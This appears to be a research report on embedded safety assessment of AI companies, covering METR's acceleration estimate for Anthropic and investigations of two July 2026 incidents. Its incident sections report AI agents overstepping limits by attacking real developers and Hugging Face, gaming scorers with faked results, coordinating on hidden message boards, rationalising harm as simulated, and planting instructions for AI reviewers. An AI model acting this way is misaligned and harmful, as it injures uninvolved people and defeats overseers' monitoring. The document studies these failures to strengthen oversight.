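In its pilot, Transluce expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, but it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant the request.

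Much of the dispute over Apollo's access concerns whom its team can talk to. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak with the team, and NPR reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an assessor is missing.

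OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that they can use an existing process to get the company to confirm what they learn informally. It added that embedded assessment has no agreed standards and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, called the access deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

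Both sides could be right. METR's access to a major training run is deep by any earlier standard for outside evaluators. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees rarely need permission to hear from a colleague who wants to talk to them. The restriction also does the most damage where embedding should help most, which is in learning what to ask for. Assessors can request a document only if they know it exists, and the person who could tell them may not be on the list.

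In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation.

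Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the scope. If Meinke is right, Apollo could examine only part of the claim about training incentives, and would have little basis for judging internal use and almost none for its second report. That would be much less than the assessment OpenAI described in November, which covered four claims in two stages. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, so readers should eventually learn what it could and could not examine.

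Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems closer to what the company heads promised. Six METR employees have been working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has already published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

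## The pace of AI research at Anthropic, judged from public and from internal evidence

Anthropic uses Claude to help build its next models, and several people outside the company have tried to estimate how much this speeds up its research. METR studied the same question using eleven weeks of internal data and published its answer on 5 November 2026. METR could also read everything the outsiders had read, so the difference between its answer and theirs gives some idea of what the extra access added.

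The pace matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to find problems in each one. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is met, roughly speaking, when AI doubles the company's rate of progress.

### What outsiders could work out

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger saw less conviction behind that rating than before, because the newest models had outgrown the company's best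 task-based tests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

Readers had to take most of this on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the document mildly reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, used the figure to estimate how much faster the company's researchers had become. If coding once took half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of planning and review, output would only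 double even if coding took no time at all. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now merge code with less thought behind it. One reader objected that teams may be trying many more ideas in code without finding good ones any more often, which the public figure can neither confirm nor rule out.

Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, shows fast growth but little sign of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic made up more of the total.

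The most useful public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI then finds the values that best fit all the results at once. A benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard for a model has little effect on that model's score, so the index can track progress for years after any single benchmark has become too easy.

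Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. It links the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. Since this speedup apparently happened without AI doing much of the research, a faster rise in scores is poor evidence on its own that AI is responsible. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

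Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI, includes many private benchmarks and can't be compared directly with Epoch's scores. Outsiders can't calculate it, but Anthropic has published some results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model. He concedes that, judging only from released models, one could defend a much calmer interpretation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Some well-informed people had expected much less acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

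METR had looked at related questions twice before with less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. A careful reader can find that kind of gap without seeing internal data.

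In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it.

### Eleven weeks with the company's data

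The larger study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared measurements from different stages of training, its own estimates of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

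*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. These dates were among the most useful items of evidence, and they let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. A timeline based on launch dates places a model too late if staff have already been using it for months, and omits it if the company never releases it.

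METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025, taking March 2024 to October 2025 as the earlier period.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

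A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and, more importantly, from the assumptions behind the scale.

Ability has no natural unit, so an analyst has to assume how difficult tasks are relative to one another. The same results imply a large recent improvement if the tasks that only the newest models can do are far harder than the older ones, and a smaller improvement if they are only slightly harder. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption moved METR's estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better guide to what the benchmarks can establish, and its lower end would mean that almost nothing has changed since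 2025.

The 1.9 figure also depends on the choice of baseline. METR's earlier period begins just before the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so 1.9 is nearly double a pace that was already fast for the industry. But Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more dramatic than it was.

The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers raises the same suspicion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case its figures could be more trustworthy. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

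METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier pace for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported this as the considerably broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A researcher may get through well-defined experiments much faster without getting better at choosing which ones to run.

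#### Is AI the cause?

A faster pace could also come from more computing power or more researchers. METR had the internal records of training compute and confidently ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation. An outsider could hardly have done this, since companies rarely publish how much computing power each training run uses.

The other causes were harder to separate. METR thought that factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its subjective estimate, which it considered substantially uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

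One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Their accounts may differ because each was describing their own part of the company, and both could be accurate.

In informal Slack polls that Brinsa describes, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast on average. METR gave these polls very little weight. People are poor judges of their own speed, and an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing time. Even accurate answers would measure how quickly staff complete tasks, and the company's models could be improving much more slowly.

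### What the internal evidence added

| Question | What an outsider could say | What METR could add from inside |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | 1.5 to 1.7 times, from figures Anthropic published | About 1.9 times, with recent unreleased models included |
| Was there one jump or a new trend? | Released models fit either | Unreleased models make a new trend more plausible |
| Does faster growth in compute explain it? | Very hard to tell | No |
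| How much is due to AI? | Rough inferences from code output | A guess of about 80% |
| What does Anthropic expect next? | Extrapolation from past models | The company's forecasts for a future model |

The internal evidence added surprisingly little about the size of the speed-up. An outsider who had followed Anthropic's system cards would already have been close to METR's answer, and the move from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9. But that outsider would have been trusting Anthropic's own calculations, while METR could do the analysis itself and see how easily the result changed.

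The unreleased models were more valuable for showing that the faster pace had continued. A single jump may never recur, but a lasting change in the trend means each new generation will keep arriving sooner than the old trend would suggest. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out a single jump. Brinsa reports more cautiously that they made a lasting change look more plausible. The cautious version seems right, since the benchmark analysis still allows for a speed-up as small as 1.1 times.

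METR depended heavily on Anthropic's records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not use Anthropic's internal systems without restriction. The company could also turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun a benchmark to check a score. This is a weakness because METR's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol had depended heavily on how it counted cheating, and similar choices could affect the scores that Anthropic supplied. METR would have had to learn about those choices from the people who made them.

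More data might not have produced a firmer answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy and had access to far more information than METR, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

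METR may also have gained little from working on site at Anthropic. It calls the study a "high-access" assessment, but it relied mostly on information that a company could send elsewhere, such as benchmark scores, staffing figures and compute records. Interviews can take place by video. Being there may have helped METR's staff learn which records to ask for, and Brinsa writes that the access exceeded their expectations. But the September assessment of Mythos 5.1 had used smaller amounts of the same kinds of evidence, which suggests that the quantity of information and the eleven weeks to study it mattered more than being on site.

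### The figure of 1.97 and the safety threshold

The internal documents made the most difference on the narrower question of whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic did not think it was close to doing. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling of progress, which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate in a single year.

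The baseline must be at least as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will accelerate progress further. METR's guess of 80% would easily meet the automation condition, so the dispute is mainly about whether progress has doubled.

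Anthropic wrote in the public August report that its leading indicators, the early signs of a change in pace, pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

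"Less than a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would naturally imagine something like 1.3 or 1.5. No method that METR or Anthropic used could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and that seems right, because the company's obligations under its policy change at two. Anyone who had only the public report could not have noticed this, so Mowshowitz's proviso about silent omissions was sensible.

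The correction was still fairly limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger study, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

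The next day, Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argued from METR's published findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold by October. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

She also explained why doubled progress would require a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. In her simple model, progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If the two contributed equally before and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and the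 growth in computing power doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra then raises this figure to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported. The match is not strong evidence, since METR had little confidence in the polls and other reasonable assumptions would have changed her estimate a lot. But her calculation shows why Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling progress from doubling its researchers' productivity.

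The baseline is the weak point in Cotra's claim about the threshold. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, while METR thought only that such causes probably played a large part. If Anthropic is right, and if the faster progress lasted long enough to count as "extended", the company would have to double that faster pace. An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier average would then fall well short. Cotra may still be right, but METR's public numbers don't establish that she is.

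Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks. When it filed to sell shares on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold.

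The last two statements are compatible. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy rightly allows this, because benchmarks measure a model after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act too late.

METR's published estimate does not confirm or refute the declaration, because it covers progress only up to October. The declaration came five days after METR's reports, but Anthropic did not attribute it to them. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, which are closer to the evidence Anthropic says it used, but those forecasts are redacted. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

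Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to record its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

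## Incidents investigated from outside and from inside

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders during two hacking tests, one on AISI's computers and one on OpenAI's. AISI held the records of the first incident and could run the model again. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the second from inside OpenAI's offices, but they had to ask OpenAI for its records and could not run the main model.

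### An alert at AISI

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to its *Incident Report*, the evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

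In the test, seven models had attempted a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

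AISI partly blames its own set-up. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to see the models' full capabilities. It also had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some tasks were also broken because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten runs with this mistake, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

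### Did Mythos 5 make an honest mistake?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, telling models more clearly what is real might be enough to fix the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by putting the model back in the same position with better information.

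On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Another model generated a fake result for each command, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

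With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it went back to the task. With all 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. This is hard to call an honest mistake, even though the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31% and such an order would normally come from the user or the developer, not from a summary.

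The model's excuses support the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Another was that the date, 2026, was a sign of a fake world. Every invalid argument they found favoured the belief that would let the model carry on, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured it because it helps a model finish tasks. They had no access to the training, so their explanation is a guess.

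Other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, although the result depends somewhat on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear just in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might well have attacked more often against easier targets.

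All of these tests were simulations, and a model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is real. But models also wrongly believe they are in simulations when doing real work. OpenAI has found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its own real internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake. The two July incidents support this recommendation, since both began as tests.

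### What Anthropic added

AISI and Anthropic each published an assessment of the same conduct on 23 October. The two teams had shared their findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the behaviour "concerning" and agrees with AISI that it affected real people and organisations.

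AISI had concentrated on the worst run, while Anthropic also reviewed the other eight. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of these Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for an AI that might review its code. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account. These findings make it harder to dismiss the worst run as a single bad sample.

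| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the incident | Its own | Supplied by AISI |
| View of the training | None | Its own records |
| Model that behaved worst | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Why newer Claude models do better | Perhaps because they recognise the test | Better training may have contributed |
| Reason to be lenient with itself | Its own test environment failed | Its own model misbehaved |

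The disagreement about newer models matters because Anthropic has since released several of them. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and they rarely or never attacked. They may have learned to respect other people's property or to recognize tests. AISI's caution fits this evidence better than a confident claim about training, though Anthropic could still be right. Anthropic could investigate this by changing the models' activations to suppress their awareness of the test and seeing whether the attacks return.

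Anthropic had already investigated four similar incidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested, the company discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. METR's staff had not yet examined the transcripts of those tests, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

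Järviniemi and colleagues cite two similar incidents elsewhere, one in an outside company's hacking test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and one in which a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

### The price of running the tests yourself

Because AISI held the records and the machines, it was well placed to investigate, but it was also responsible for what its agents did to strangers. After the alert, it stopped all related evaluations and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models, which delayed testing that might have found other dangers.

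AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, and it is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It now checks that each task has a solution within the rules. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had to search around 40,000 old transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

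A test without internet access may also understate what a model can do, because real attackers have that access. Simulating the internet is safer but less convincing. For security reasons, UK AISI had another model simulate the whole exercise when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In 89% of runs, Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore much harder to interpret than Mythos 5's 60%, and AISI left Astra out of its main analysis of the replays for the same reason.

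Moving the tests to a developer's premises would shift some of these burdens to the developer but would not remove the danger. The second July incident began on OpenAI's own systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. Eight days after the disclosure, OpenAI agreed to let in three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days on site over three visits, the last ending on 16 August.

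METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and set up a message board. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 then took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

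The agents were trying to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding clues about the scorer. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

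METR also looked at whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), the agents faked results. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, and the reasoning it read was about fooling the scorer, not people. METR acknowledges that better fakes would have been harder to find.

These agents reasoned quite differently from Mythos 5. They often recognised that the attack was out of scope, and one wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few expressed ethical doubts, and at least one refused to take part, but most joined in anyway. Anyone reading their reasoning in real time would have had plenty of warning. Mythos 5's excuses are harder for a monitor to catch. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look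 legitimate.

#### What the investigators could not do

The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too. That was sensible for a model that had just led an attack, but it meant METR could not run the kind of experiment AISI ran, in which AISI changed one fact to see whether Mythos 5 still attacked. METR could only read what the agents had written about their reasons. It sampled 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an AI classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. This is good evidence of what the agents were thinking about, but it doesn't show whether they would have stopped if told there was no such check.

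METR also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request data. The first set, of about 285 transcripts, came from OpenAI's own search for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this was incomplete. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR checked this larger collection by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each back to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The check did not depend on OpenAI's description of the data, though OpenAI had supplied the messages as well.

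Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits on them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

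The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that they lied, but it isn't confident it would have noticed. The broad story is probably accurate, since it rests on message counts, interviews with nine OpenAI researchers and transcripts that people checked by hand, but the smaller anecdotes and the percentages should be treated with more caution.

OpenAI had also limited the scope of the inquiry, so METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of the behaviour, but METR could not investigate this further. AISI, working from its own offices, had faced the same limit with Mythos 5.

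### Would someone already inside have caught it?

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is true almost by definition for the research model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it and outsiders would have had no final checkpoint to test. The attack also depended on thousands of agents running for days, many of them on impossible tasks, and sharing a piece of OpenAI's software. An ordinary pre-release test doesn't reproduce those conditions.

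But outsiders did have some warning about the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tested it in June and found that it cheated more than any other public model on the same set-up. Outsiders can also study how cheating spreads between agents, as Vaid did. A good arm's-length evaluator could have told OpenAI that these agents would cheat and might encourage one another, but could not have told it that they would find a way to communicate on OpenAI's own network.

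An assessor inside the company would have had several chances to notice. The dates below come from METR and, through it, from OpenAI. The last column is a judgement about what an assessor could have done.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Opening for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Agents used unsanctioned message boards in training | Good, with access to training records |
| 26 June | An agent gained administrator rights over an internal software store | Slight, unless an alarm reached the assessor |
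| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic caused an outage; OpenAI investigated and replaced the store, erasing the messages | Good, if staff shared what they found |
| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments | An objection, with no power to enforce it |
| 8–10 July | Agents set up new boards and organised their cheating | Good, if someone was reading the boards |
| 11–13 July | The main attack on Hugging Face | Too late to do more than shorten it |

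OpenAI's staff knew in early July that agents had gained administrator rights. They paused several evaluations, fixed the weakness and started again, and within about four days agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. An assessor with the same information could have prevented this only by interpreting it differently and persuading OpenAI to wait. That is possible, since a security team naturally looks for the vulnerability, while someone studying alignment might have worried more about why so many agents were cooperating to cheat. But the assessor's assignment would have had to cover that question.

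The other incidents also give reason to doubt that inside access is enough. AISI's staff had complete access to their own test and did not notice the misbehaviour for three days. Anthropic had the transcripts of its January incident for about seven months. In both cases the evidence was available, but nobody was looking at it. An assessor who had been searching OpenAI's training runs since May, as METR is now doing with a later run, would have had a fair chance of finding the message boards, but one who arrived in July to review the company's alignment tests probably would not have.

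There is a stronger case that embedding makes an inquiry faster. Charnock and colleagues argue that it does because the terms of access are already in place and the assessors know the company's systems. The attack ended on 13 July, but METR did not reach an agreement with OpenAI until 29 July. Its investigators then had to learn how the data fitted together. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, was a project stage rather than the name of one of the agents organising the work.

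An assessor already in place might also have asked OpenAI to keep a secure copy of the research model available for experiments. OpenAI could reasonably have refused, but someone would at least have raised the question before the company sealed the model off.

More speed would not have explained where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants to investigate this by running classifiers over a developer's training data to see how often similar incidents occurred there. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI could have allowed the classifier search in August, but it had ruled the question of the behaviour's origin out of scope before the investigators arrived.

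## Government staff inside companies: secondments, classified testing and resident inspectors

OpenAI decided when METR and Redwood could come in, how long they could stay and what they could ask about. A government could claim the right to decide those things, as governments do when they inspect banks and nuclear power plants. But no government has published findings by its own staff working inside an AI company, and there is no good public evidence that AISI, CAISI or the European Union's AI Office has placed evaluators in one. The case for placing government staff inside AI companies depends largely on what inspectors have achieved in older industries, and the best evidence of that comes from banking.

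### Secondments, so far in the other direction

Think tanks and companies have placed people in government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology sent senior staff to work in AISI's parent department, which makes British AI policy. Faculty, the firm that now leads Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic, placed an employee there too. In one case the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme and seconded them straight back to their old job. Officials may have learned something about the industry from these secondments, but they are unlikely to have learned how OpenAI or Anthropic monitors its agents.

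Suppose AISI instead seconded an engineer to a developer's safety team for six months. She would learn how the company trains and monitors its models, probably in more detail than any visiting evaluator. But she would be working for the company, under a confidentiality agreement, and nobody would have asked her to look for its mistakes. The posting would be very good training for an evaluator, but it would not produce a report that anyone else could read.

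AISI gets some of its inside knowledge by hiring. It lists a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. This inside knowledge goes out of date quickly because the industry changes its training methods every few months.

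People also move from government to the industry. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records one meeting with the company, at a round table, and no suggestion that he made decisions in office in expectation of the job.

Britain also has cooperative arrangements with developers that fall well short of inspection. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco* reported in 2024 that the government wanted an office there partly to engage with the largest AI companies. AISI has since announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and the government has a memorandum with Anthropic on "AI opportunities". A nearby office makes it easier to meet engineers informally, which has some value, but it gives AISI no right to see their logs.

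### The American agreements and classified testing

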